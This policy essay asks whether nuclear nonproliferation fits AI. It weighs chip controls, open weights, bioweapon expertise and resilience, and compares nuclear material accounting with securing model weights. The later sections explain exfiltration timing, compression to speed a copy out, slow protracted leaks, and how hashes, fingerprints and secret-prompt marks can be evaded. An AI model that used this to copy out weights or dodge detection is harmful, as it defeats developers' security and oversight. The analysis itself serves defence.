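Ouagrham-Gormley's work is mainly about biological weapons, so it can't directly show what stops nuclear ones. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says that a nuclear programme faces two barriers, material and expertise, while a biological programme faces only the second. She cites earlier research, based on interviews with American weapon scientists, which found that turning a civilian physicist into a nuclear weapons physicist takes five to ten years. George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, summarises her view that experts underestimate how hard biological weapons are to develop because they apply a framework from nuclear weapons, where scarce material is the main obstacle.

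Much of the expertise is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes how a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, received extensive written protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon designed in Russia. Production still took five years. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the Russian designers came to work with them, and adapting the process to the site then took three more years. The finished weapon differed from the original.

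Released weights resemble finished material much more than a design, in that they largely remove the need for this kind of skill in making a model. The developer's engineers have already used their judgement about data, architecture and failed runs to produce the weights. A recipient needs some competence to set up and adapt the model, but doesn't have to work beside the people who trained it.

Released weights can replace different parts of an attacker's work, depending on the task. In a cyberattack, a model can do much of the work itself, because both the work and the target are digital. Astral Codex Ten describes current systems as very good at hacking, perhaps superhuman. For a biological weapon, the model's output is mostly instructions, which someone has to carry out with living organisms and real equipment, so the comparison with a weapon design fits much better here. Ouagrham-Gormley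 argues that AI instructions don't give a novice laboratory skills, and that a novice can't spot the critical errors that experiments have found in those instructions. Better models may make fewer errors, but she argues that even perfect instructions would need adapting to local equipment, water and materials.

Others think this barrier is much weaker. Amodei worries that sufficiently capable models could help people quickly weaponise viruses that could cause a pandemic, using widely available materials, while defences would take years. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 post by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak for the biosecurity group SecureBio, draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. It argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not count on inexperience for protection.

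The two sides are partly describing different weapons. Ouagrham-Gormley's main cases are state programmes that tried to produce reliable weapons on a large scale, so their difficulties are weaker evidence about a crude attack by a few people. Jia and colleagues consider the easiest path, which may be open to far more people. Past attacks offer some support for Ouagrham-Gormley. Astral Codex Ten notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups is zero. But most of those attackers had no capable model to consult.

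Ouagrham-Gormley wants any regulation to be based on observing what scientists who use AI tools can do in their laboratories. These observations would show how much the tools help people who already have bench skills, but they would not settle her disagreement with Jia and colleagues, which is about people with few or no bench skills.

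## The case that AI has no equivalent of fissile material

Treating chips or weights as AI's fissile material assumes that someone can keep at least one of them from people who would misuse it. Some critics think nothing in AI is scarce enough, or will stay scarce long enough, to support a nuclear-style regime. Others accept that chip controls work for a while but object to building a long-term policy on them. Several critics want governments to put more effort into preparing for capabilities that will spread anyway.

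### Can suppliers shut anyone out?

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel. Its members supply some countries and refuse others, which only works if the refused countries can't get the goods elsewhere. The commentary identifies no input to AI that meets this condition. Chips come closest, but it cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. It also predicts that Chinese companies will match foreign chipmakers in time, since export controls make substitutes more profitable.

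The critics are asking whether a few governments can keep a whole class of goods from a determined country for decades, which is a broader sense of "excludable" than the one Sastry and colleagues applied to the holder of a single chip. A cloud company's ability to disconnect a customer doesn't show that a cartel can shut out China.

The commentators probably overstate how secure the nuclear cartel is. They write that nuclear technology depends on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials", but the main obstacle to a bomb is the enrichment or reprocessing plant, not the ore. Both cartels therefore depend on an industrial lead, and how long they last depends mainly on how quickly others catch up.

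Klyman and Piliero accept the likeness between AI chips and enrichment, but they object that peaceful and dangerous uses are harder to separate in AI. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing spent fuel. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, designed so that the partner receives fuel and agrees not to enrich. AI has no separate step of this kind for a customer to give up. A system that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, so a supplier has no simple condition of sale that permits one use and prevents the other.

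Defenders of input controls reply that inspectors can at least watch the hardware. According to Hatz's summary of a 2023 study, Baker examined successes and failures in verifying nuclear arms control. He concluded that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already handled, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. Verification would help signatories trust one another, but it would do less about a country that stays outside the treaty and builds its own chips.

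### What better methods do to chip controls

Critics also argue that developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, says American policy is based on a hardware-centred view that the technology "has since outgrown". Developers can also improve models through more efficient algorithms, better model designs and cheaper inference. The comment's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a high-performing open-weight model at far lower cost than its American competitors. Chatham House attributes this to better memory management and synthetic (computer-generated) training data rather than access to the best chips. But it accepts that American export controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

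How much this matters depends on what the controls are meant to achieve. Take the earlier formula, in which a model's capability score rises with the logarithm of its training compute. Suppose two developers use the same methods but have different amounts of compute, C₁ and C₂, and that better methods then make each operation worth m of the old ones. Their scores become

S₁ = θ log(m·C₁) + ν

S₂ = θ log(m·C₂) + ν

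The gap between them is θ log(C₁/C₂), because m cancels out. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute stays just as far behind, however efficient both become. But the compute needed to reach any fixed score falls by a factor of m. Better methods therefore steadily weaken controls meant to keep a particular dangerous ability from small groups, but do little to weaken those meant to keep one great power ahead of another.

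The calculation assumes that both developers get the new methods at the same time. The gap narrows if a chip shortage pushes Chinese developers to find better methods first, as Chatham House's account of DeepSeek suggests, and widens if American developers find them first and keep them secret.

Chatham House still supports controls and proposes three layers of them: compute thresholds that limit the training of powerful models, restrictions on what queries people can run and at what scale, and identity checks for people who use frontier systems through the cloud. A rival would find it harder to get around all three than to smuggle chips. However, the last two don't apply to anyone who runs downloaded weights on their own hardware.

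### Continuous and binary value

The AI Frontiers commentators also argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even a crude bomb changes its position in the world. They see the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a sign of how much that difference matters. AI is more like aircraft carriers or combustion engines, where better versions are more useful but no single acquisition transforms a country's position. If a free model slightly behind the frontier is good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states will have much less reason to stockpile controlled chips, and withholding the chips will prevent few important uses.

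Defenders of controls can also use this argument. If value is continuous, a control that sometimes fails still does some good, because a rival with a weaker model is worse off than one with a stronger model, whereas if value were binary, a single failure would defeat the control almost completely. The commentators come close to saying so when they write that export controls provide "a window of time" and that the policy question is how to use it.

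AI's value is not continuous for every purpose, either. Instructions for making a pathogen may be nearly useless to a novice until they are reliable enough to follow, and then very dangerous. The commentators acknowledge that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Hendrycks and colleagues designed much of their strategy around that possibility, so the two sides disagree here more about where AI is heading than about how nuclear controls work.

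In place of an "IAEA for AI", the commentators would rely on standards bodies and existing regulators, following examples such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. Klyman and Piliero point to agreements about conduct. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, although neither could stop the other from acquiring the means. The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union restrained how their navies behaved near each other, but not which ships they had. Such agreements can influence governments, and regulators can influence companies with customers and offices, but neither has much influence over a criminal group that has downloaded a model.

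The works that Hatz reviewed contain many of the same objections. Most analyses of an IAEA for AI stress its limits, including the IAEA's own difficulties with enforcement, how quickly software changes, the large role of private companies, and the lack of a shared alarm like the one that followed Hiroshima. Several propose combining functions from different institutions instead of copying one.

Hatz also points to a political condition that has little to do with scarce inputs. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations after the Second World War, would have given an international body control of fissile raw materials and all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz covers, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that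 the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. If they are right, a scarce input is not enough to produce a control regime.

### How much did nuclear supply controls achieve?

Kemp disputes an assumption shared by many critics of the comparison, that controlling material worked for nuclear weapons. The history of enrichment explains why. During the Second World War, the gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed about 12,000 people at its peak and covered 44 acres under a single roof. Kemp writes, in a passage Milan quotes, that by 1945 the plant used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. The centrifuge made plants of that scale unnecessary. Its basic design then stayed the same for half a century while ordinary manufacturing improved.

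Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Kemp also draws on formerly secret American and British government studies, and warns that a hidden centrifuge programme is extremely hard to detect.

Some of these countries, such as Italy and Sweden, developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. Kemp told MIT News that most states probably value good economic and security ties with the United States and its partners more than a weapon they don't urgently need. Norms against nuclear weapons also discourage states from building them. It is harder to dissuade states that have few such ties, feel threatened by a superpower, or fear for their existence.

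The record of the nuclear black market supports Kemp's doubts about supply controls. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company affiliated with the European enrichment consortium Urenco. He used the job to steal centrifuge drawings, according to The Dispatch's *The Lasting Legacy of A.Q. Khan* (2021). He then built a network to buy parts for Pakistan's enrichment programme and, as RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* describes, later used it to sell nuclear technology for profit. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the network marketed centrifuge designs, finished centrifuges, entire enrichment plants and a weapon design to Iran, Libya and North Korea. One cargo for Libya contained thousands of centrifuge components from a factory in Malaysia.

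North Korea may later have come to need fewer foreign suppliers. Kemp and Joshua Pollack, a security consultant, searched its technical journals, patents, propaganda and records of official visits for signs of nuclear work. Kemp says in MIT News that they found evidence that the country had become better able to make centrifuges and other equipment itself. He was cautious about the finding because some of the evidence showed only laboratory work, not industrial production. Import controls can't block parts that a country makes itself, and intelligence agencies that count imports will underestimate the programme's growth.

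Yet nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than people expected. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 more countries might acquire them within a decade, while the US Defense Department predicted eight (Knox and Squassoni, 2021). At the start of 2026, there were nine nuclear-armed states in total, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported in Beijing Bulletin's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026).

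Kemp attributes this mainly to political restraint. Gheorghe, in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), gives more of the credit to control of supply. When many countries compete to sell nuclear technology, a buyer can play them off against one another and obtain better terms, including weaker conditions on use. Great powers can limit that competition, but they find it harder when they are intense rivals. Gheorghe counts the states that acquired the bomb in each period:

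| Period | Relations between the great powers | States that acquired the bomb | States that gave it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Bitter rivalry | 7 | 0 |
| 1975–90 | Improved relations | 2 | 0 |
| 1991–2014 | One dominant power | 1 | 1 (South Africa) |

Carlson (2022) also regards the difficulty of enrichment and reprocessing as a major obstacle to proliferation. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that sanctions have limited proliferation too, but that selection effects hide most of their success. Countries that fear sanctions tend not to start a weapons programme, so governments impose them mainly on countries that were willing to endure them.

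The counts fit Gheorghe's theory, but they don't rule out the others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, suppliers began to coordinate after India's test in 1974, and Miller dates the change in American sanctions policy to the late 1970s. Ten cases are too few to separate influences that appeared so close together. Kemp's evidence shows that a competent and determined state could probably have got round the controls, but not that the controls had no effect. Kemp still thinks they are useful against more advanced centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. They can also make things harder for a state like Libya, which failed despite the Khan network's help.

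Kemp's explanation doesn't extend well to the terrorists and criminals who might misuse released weights. Political restraint works because governments have alliances and trade to lose, and these groups have neither. It may work better on the companies that publish the weights, since they answer to governments. But Gheorghe's theory predicts failure where many suppliers compete and the great powers are rivals, and both conditions hold in AI. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the previous year. If Washington stopped American developers from releasing weights, it would probably push more users towards Chinese models.

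### Adaptation buffers

If controls can only delay the spread of a capability, their value depends on what people do with the delay. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, builds a policy on this idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that AI could help attackers cause catastrophic harm and that society can't yet reliably prevent such harm, but she rejects their solution of keeping such AI from dangerous groups indefinitely.

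Toner separates "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". A government can track who is building the most advanced AI by watching the largest clusters, because the best model keeps getting more expensive to train. But to stop novices from attacking a power grid, it has to restrict a fixed level of ability, which keeps getting cheaper to reach. Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors would at first watch only large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In AI, she writes, a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years.

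She calls the period between a capability first appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this period, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to scale up vaccine production quickly. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field. Governments can lengthen the buffer by modestly delaying wide release, or by learning earlier that a capability is on its way, for example through uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task.

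A simple calculation shows how much time higher costs can buy. Suppose that a capability costs C to reproduce when it first appears, that this cost falls by a factor of k each year, and that a group can spend B. The group can afford the capability after

t = log(C/B) / log(k) years

If the cost starts at $100 million and falls to a third each year, a group with $100,000 has to wait about 6.3 years. Controls that double the group's costs add about seven and a half months, and controls that raise them tenfold add 2.1 years. These figures are illustrative, but whenever costs fall at a constant rate, each doubling adds the same delay, and the faster costs fall, the shorter that delay is.

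Published weights shorten the wait, because the group no longer has to pay for training. The wait then lasts only as long as the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which recent estimates put at months rather than years.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses an economic model to reach a similar conclusion. As costs fall, more actors find a capability worth acquiring, so controls can weaken even if policy stays the same. Governments can keep controls effective for longer by choosing enforcement methods whose cost rises slowly as the number of actors grows. Sytsma would use that time to protect the inputs needed to turn an AI capability into a particular harm, since these may remain scarce after the models are widely available. Synthetic DNA is one candidate for biological attacks, and it has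 some of the physical scarcity that weights lack, but a comparable input for cyberattacks is harder to name.

Supporters of compute controls share some of these views. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute policy may determine only when a capability spreads, not whether it does. Lennart Heim, one of Sastry's co-authors, also co-wrote *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which calls for measures to reduce the harm from AI that has already spread, alongside efforts to influence its development and spread.

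Toner thinks chip export controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight graphics processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a frontier cluster. She suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position. She says her argument doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control, and that the buffers may be too short to prevent a catastrophe if progress is very fast.

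### Resilience instead of denial

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. The core techniques of AI are well known, they write, and a rival state can match the most advanced models within months. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central.

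They call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if governments had relied on it and neglected other defences. They also expect enforcement to become more intrusive. To keep a dangerous capability scarce, a government would have to restrict open weights, then paid access to capable closed models, and perhaps license each release. They note that the American government once restricted encryption because it could help criminals. Courts and officials eventually loosened the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

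Kapoor and Narayanan's model for resilience is the response to earlier computer attacks. When worms spread through networks and caused billions of dollars in damage, developers improved browsers and operating systems, tested and patched their software more thoroughly, and paid people to report flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders often benefited more from these tools than attackers did, because they had fuller access to their own systems. The two admit that the change was painful, and that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading websites.

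That history is encouraging but may not be a close guide. A tool that finds flaws still leaves an attacker to choose a target, break in and move through the network, whereas AI agents can do much of that work. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for a large organisation to adopt new technology, as many defenders do. The essay names schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems at risk.

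In biology, their proposals include screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking access to dangerous materials. These are also supply controls, but they apply to the ingredients of a weapon, not to the AI model. They would therefore work even against an attacker who didn't use AI, which is one of the main attractions of resilience as a policy.

Kapoor and Narayanan write that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies and industries, and that the American federal government is not known for being good at this. They want to repair ordinary policymaking rather than give up on it. Someone who favours input controls could argue that this weakness is a reason to prefer chip rules, which need the cooperation of a few companies and governments, while resilience needs action from thousands of institutions. Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip export controls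 as a modest intervention on which reasonable people can differ, and accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

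## Whether copies of weights can be counted and safeguarded like nuclear material

Anyone who wants to restrict powerful weights to a few holders needs a way to check that the weights haven't spread. Inspectors check nuclear material mainly by keeping accounts of it. An IAEA bulletin gives the objective of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities". The agency defines both "timely" and "significant" numerically, which makes it possible to test how well the method would work for weights.

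### How inspectors keep nuclear accounts

Operators divide a nuclear plant into material balance areas. The IAEA (2022), in its safeguards glossary, defines these as areas where it is possible to determine the quantity in every transfer in or out and, when necessary, the stock inside. The operator records each transfer and, usually once a year, stops to measure everything on hand. The difference between the books and the measured stock is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

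MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the opening stock, X is receipts and other increases, Y is shipments and other decreases, and PE is the closing stock. A plant that opens the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900 should have 600 left. If the operator finds only 590, the MUF is 10 kilograms.

For items that inspectors can count, such as fuel assemblies, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure requires an investigation. For powders, liquids and gases, the IAEA expects some discrepancy, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to the equipment.

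Inspectors judge a possible loss against the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. It allows for waste in manufacturing, so it differs from a critical mass. How quickly they should detect the loss depends on how long it would take to turn the material into metal weapon parts. The table combines the IAEA's quantities and conversion times with the standard detection goals given by Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

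| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

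Accounting alone can't meet these goals at the largest plants. A plant roughly the size of Japan's Rokkasho reprocesses 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. The IAEA's expected uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing is 1%, or 80 kilograms at such a plant. Inspectors who find a discrepancy of that size can't tell whether it is ordinary measurement error or ten significant quantities of missing plutonium.

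The loss that they could detect reliably is larger still, because the 1% is only one standard deviation. Lyman gives the formula

E = 3.29 × δ × A

where E is the smallest loss that accounting should catch, δ is the relative uncertainty and A is the amount handled between stocktakings. For this plant E is 263 kilograms, or nearly 33 significant quantities. The factor 3.29 is twice 1.645. An alarm set 1.645 standard deviations above zero goes off falsely 5% of the time, and a real loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger to set it off 95% of the time. On the same assumptions, a loss of 80 kilograms would trigger the alarm in about 26% of cases. A loss of 8 kilograms, enough for a bomb, would trigger it in about 6%, hardly more often than no loss at all.

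More frequent stocktaking would help. With a weekly balance, A would fall to about 154 kilograms and E to about 5 kilograms, which is below one significant quantity. But Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, point out that a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week. Operators would instead have to estimate the material while it was still moving through the pipes, which is less accurate.

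Accounting still catches losses that other systems miss. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a broken feed pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. Several safety indicators were malfunctioning, and Lyman recounts that the first warning came in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, when the safeguards department reported that its figures no longer matched.

Inspectors add seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and some IAEA seals use a fibre-optic loop and log every opening electronically. Kuperman and colleagues note that neither seals nor cameras can cover much of a reprocessing plant, because it has too many pipes, valves and tanks. But when a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors can go back and measure the material, and the IAEA relies on that measurement to determine whether any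 is missing.

### A theft that leaves the books in balance

The MUF equation works because matter is conserved, so plutonium that a thief has taken is no longer in the plant. Reactors create plutonium, but operators can calculate how much from the reactor's power and record it. The same accounting would not reveal a theft of model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

Suppose that a developer holds one master copy of its weights and an intruder copies it. The opening stock is one, nothing has arrived or left according to the books, and the closing stock is one:

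MUF = (1 + 0 − 0) − 1 = 0

A developer that starts the week with 200 copies of a model's weights on its servers, makes 1,000 more and deletes 900 should have 300 left. It will count 300 whether or not somebody has secretly made another copy and taken it elsewhere.

Counting files is more exact than measuring plutonium. A computer can check every known copy bit by bit, so weights can be counted as whole items, like fuel assemblies, without the 1% measurement error that could conceal a theft of plutonium. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, though, so the count doesn't change. Better instruments could narrow the uncertainty at a reprocessing plant, but no improvement in counting would reveal a stolen copy.

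Nuclear accounts are very imperfect, so it would be unfair to demand perfect ones for AI. Safeguards are also meant to deter, and a modest chance of detection may be enough for that. The risk of being caught by stock accounts rises with the amount of plutonium someone diverts, but these accounts create no risk for someone who copies weights, however many copies they make.

If a seal on a plutonium store is broken, inspectors can measure the material again, which can show that nothing is missing. But if an access log for weights has a two-hour gap, checking the files afterwards can't show whether anyone copied them. Recovering a stolen file doesn't help much either, since nobody can prove that the thief didn't keep another copy.

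### How fast a copy can leave

A developer can, however, measure the data that leaves its network, and large models take time to move. The time in seconds is

t = 8S / B

where S is the file's size in bytes and B is the speed of the connection in bits per second. A 500-gigabyte file takes 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes, on a one-gigabit link. On a ten-gigabit link it takes under seven minutes. An intruder might also shrink the file first. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the size to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality, and would bring the one-gigabit transfer down to about 17 minutes.

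The IAEA's goal of detecting missing plutonium within a month would be useless for model weights. The goal makes sense for plutonium because a state needs days or weeks to turn it into weapon parts, and other governments can use that time to respond. A thief with suitable chips can load stolen weights and start using them almost at once. The theft would have to be detected during the transfer, so that an automatic system could cut the connection before the whole file was copied. This would prevent the loss, which nuclear accounting is not designed to do.

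A developer can make weights take longer to copy out by limiting outgoing traffic. For a 500-gigabyte transfer to take 30 days, the developer would have to hold all outgoing traffic to about 1.5 megabits a second. If each token, the fragment of a word that a language model handles as one unit, takes four bytes, that limit would allow about 48,000 tokens of uncompressed text a second. At 50 tokens a second for each user, fewer than a thousand people could use the model at once. Such a limit might suit a model that a company keeps for its own researchers, but not a popular public product.

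### One copy as a significant quantity

Inspectors use the significant quantity for plutonium to decide how much effort to spend. They can tolerate the loss of a few grams, and they concentrate on places that hold many kilograms. A thief of model weights needs only one full copy, because it can be duplicated. A model is normally useless if a large part of its weights is missing, but an intruder could take the file in pieces over several months, a tactic nuclear inspectors call "protracted diversion". A monitor therefore has to add up small outflows over a long period as well as watch for large ones.

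That leaves the choice of which models to protect, for which no measure works as neatly as enrichment does for uranium. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft security standard for AI laboratories, applies its strictest rules to "covered models", which are models above a capability threshold that each organisation sets for itself. The threshold serves the same purpose as a significant quantity in nuclear safeguards, which is the amount of material, such as plutonium, that counts as enough for a bomb. But nuclear operators don't set that amount themselves, while two AI companies could choose different thresholds.

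The threshold also has to account for what is already public. In a report on securing model weights, RAND (2024) observes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it. A closed model that is no more capable than a public one may still have commercial value, but guarding it does little for public safety.

### Custody in place of counting

Before release, the practical substitute for counting copies is to control who can reach them. RAND's report, based partly on interviews with 32 experts, sets out five security levels, defined by the attackers that a system could probably withstand:

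| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Those institutions' top-priority operations |

Safeguarding weights is a large task. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways an attacker might get at the weights.

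At SL1, an organisation restricts access and keeps an access log. At SL2, it stores the weights only on servers, logs every sensitive interaction and monitors the copies on its own network. These records can show that an unusual account read the weights or that a copy appeared where it shouldn't be. They are of little use against someone who uses a stolen password to do what its owner normally does, or an administrator who can edit the log. RAND warns that SL2 doesn't cover insiders, even though they are among the biggest risks at that level.

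SL3 is meant to remove opportunities to copy the weights. Most people who work with a model need its answers, not the weights, so the organisation can keep the weights on dedicated machines and let staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive operations need approval from more than one person, and automated systems look for abnormal behaviour. This is close to the idea of a sealed container, but an attacker can still reach the weights by finding a flaw in the interface or the machine beneath it, or by recruiting enough of the people who give approval.

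The draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes what SL5 might require. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from the leading AI laboratories. They assume a state-backed adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people working for years and up to $1 billion. They propose a network with no outside connection. The most sensitive models would sit inside it in "weight enclaves", each within a single building, where only approved and signed code could run. People entering the protected areas unescorted would need the highest internal clearance, and two would have to be present.

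Each enclave has a physical limit on outgoing data, which the task force intends to stop the weights from leaving even if every other defence fails. Unlike a log, the limit works even when nobody recognises an attack. It may not stop slow leaks whose total nobody tracks, or anything a person can carry out of the door.

Larger transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted drives, which makes something like nuclear item accounting possible again. Because a drive is a physical object, staff can number it, seal it and sign for it at both ends, and they will notice a missing drive when they count them. Someone could still copy a drive and put it back, but the copy would be useless without the key. The accounting therefore depends on protecting the key, which is a small piece of information and even easier to copy than the weights.

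Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that commercial AI chips don't yet meet the draft's requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on protections in a separate processor, and manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks. They are also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and they expect that the rule on drives could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

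### What laboratories have reached

There is little public evidence of how well laboratories actually secure their weights. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and closed weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that laboratories' security levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" and that weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this should become less common. That practice would not meet even RAND's SL2, which requires weights to be stored only on servers.

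Some companies have disclosed individual security measures. Anthropic, for instance, announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit the outgoing bandwidth of systems that hold its weights. A single measure doesn't show that a company has reached one of RAND's security levels, because the benchmark for each level includes dozens of measures and builds on those for the levels below.

SL5 is still a plan. The task force published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026 and wants laboratories to be able to meet it by 2028 or 2029. It started with buildings, chips and staff vetting because companies can't add these at short notice. A laboratory that trains a model worth stealing in 2026 will therefore have to protect it at a lower security level.

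RAND finds that leading models have leaked irretrievably at least once, and perhaps twice. Its sources concern Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Meta had shared its weights with approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked the other model. In both cases the weights had legitimately left the developer's custody before they leaked, so stronger security at the developer's data centre would not have helped.

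### Security is not the same as inspection

Even at SL5, a laboratory's security protects it against thieves but does not check on the laboratory itself. IAEA safeguards do check on the owner, because the state that runs a plant may be the one diverting its material. Lyman notes that the IAEA has no formal authority over theft by groups within a country, which is left to national systems.

RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft deal almost entirely with theft. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager accredits its facilities. If the company secretly gave a copy of the weights to its government, the people responsible for the logs could help hide the transfer. An outside inspector would need records that the company couldn't alter. The IAEA meets a similar need by using cryptography to show that data from its equipment is genuine.

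AI companies might resist inspections to protect proprietary technology, as nuclear operators do. In 2004 Brazil at first kept IAEA inspectors from seeing equipment at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it was protecting such technology, and the two sides later reached an agreement. An inspector who came to check an AI developer's weights could easily learn something about its methods that would help a competitor. A later RAND report notes that such insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people, which makes them much harder to contain than weights.

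### Identifying weights after release

Once a developer has published its weights, everyone who downloads them has the equivalent of a significant quantity. It is still possible to recognise a model when it turns up. The nearest nuclear counterpart is environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth and analyse the dust. The IAEA uses these traces to learn what a plant has handled, but cannot tell from them how much material exists.

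The simplest tool is a file hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, which is always the same for identical files and practically never the same for different ones. A hosting site can compare each upload with a list of hashes and block exact copies of a forbidden model. Users can check that the file they downloaded is the one the developer published. But changing a single weight produces a different hash, and so does saving the model in another number format, so anyone who wants to avoid the list can do so in minutes. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the hash, so people often avoid the list without noticing.

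Fingerprinting looks for resemblance instead of identity. Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly, so a model and its descendant remain much more alike than two models that developers trained separately. An examiner who has both sets of weights can measure this. A crude comparison is easy to fool, because a network can have different weights and still behave identically. In a simple network with two layers,

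y = W₂ f(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) f(PW₁x)

where x is the input, y is the output, W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights, and f acts on each internal unit separately. P shuffles the order of the units, and Pᵀ reverses the shuffle. The output doesn't change, but almost every number in the file is in a different place. Better tests compare features that shuffling leaves alone. Enough further training can still wear the resemblance away, though it costs the evader computing power and may damage the model.

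Someone checking whether a model was copied often has no access to the suspected copy's weights, only to a service that runs them. A developer can prepare for this by training the original model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. If a competitor's service gives the same answer, it is probably running a copy. Someone who suspects that a copied model contains such a mark can try to remove or hide it by training the model further, filtering its inputs and outputs, or blending its weights with those of a related model. The test also cannot detect a copy on a private machine with no outside users, which is how a criminal group or an army would probably run one.

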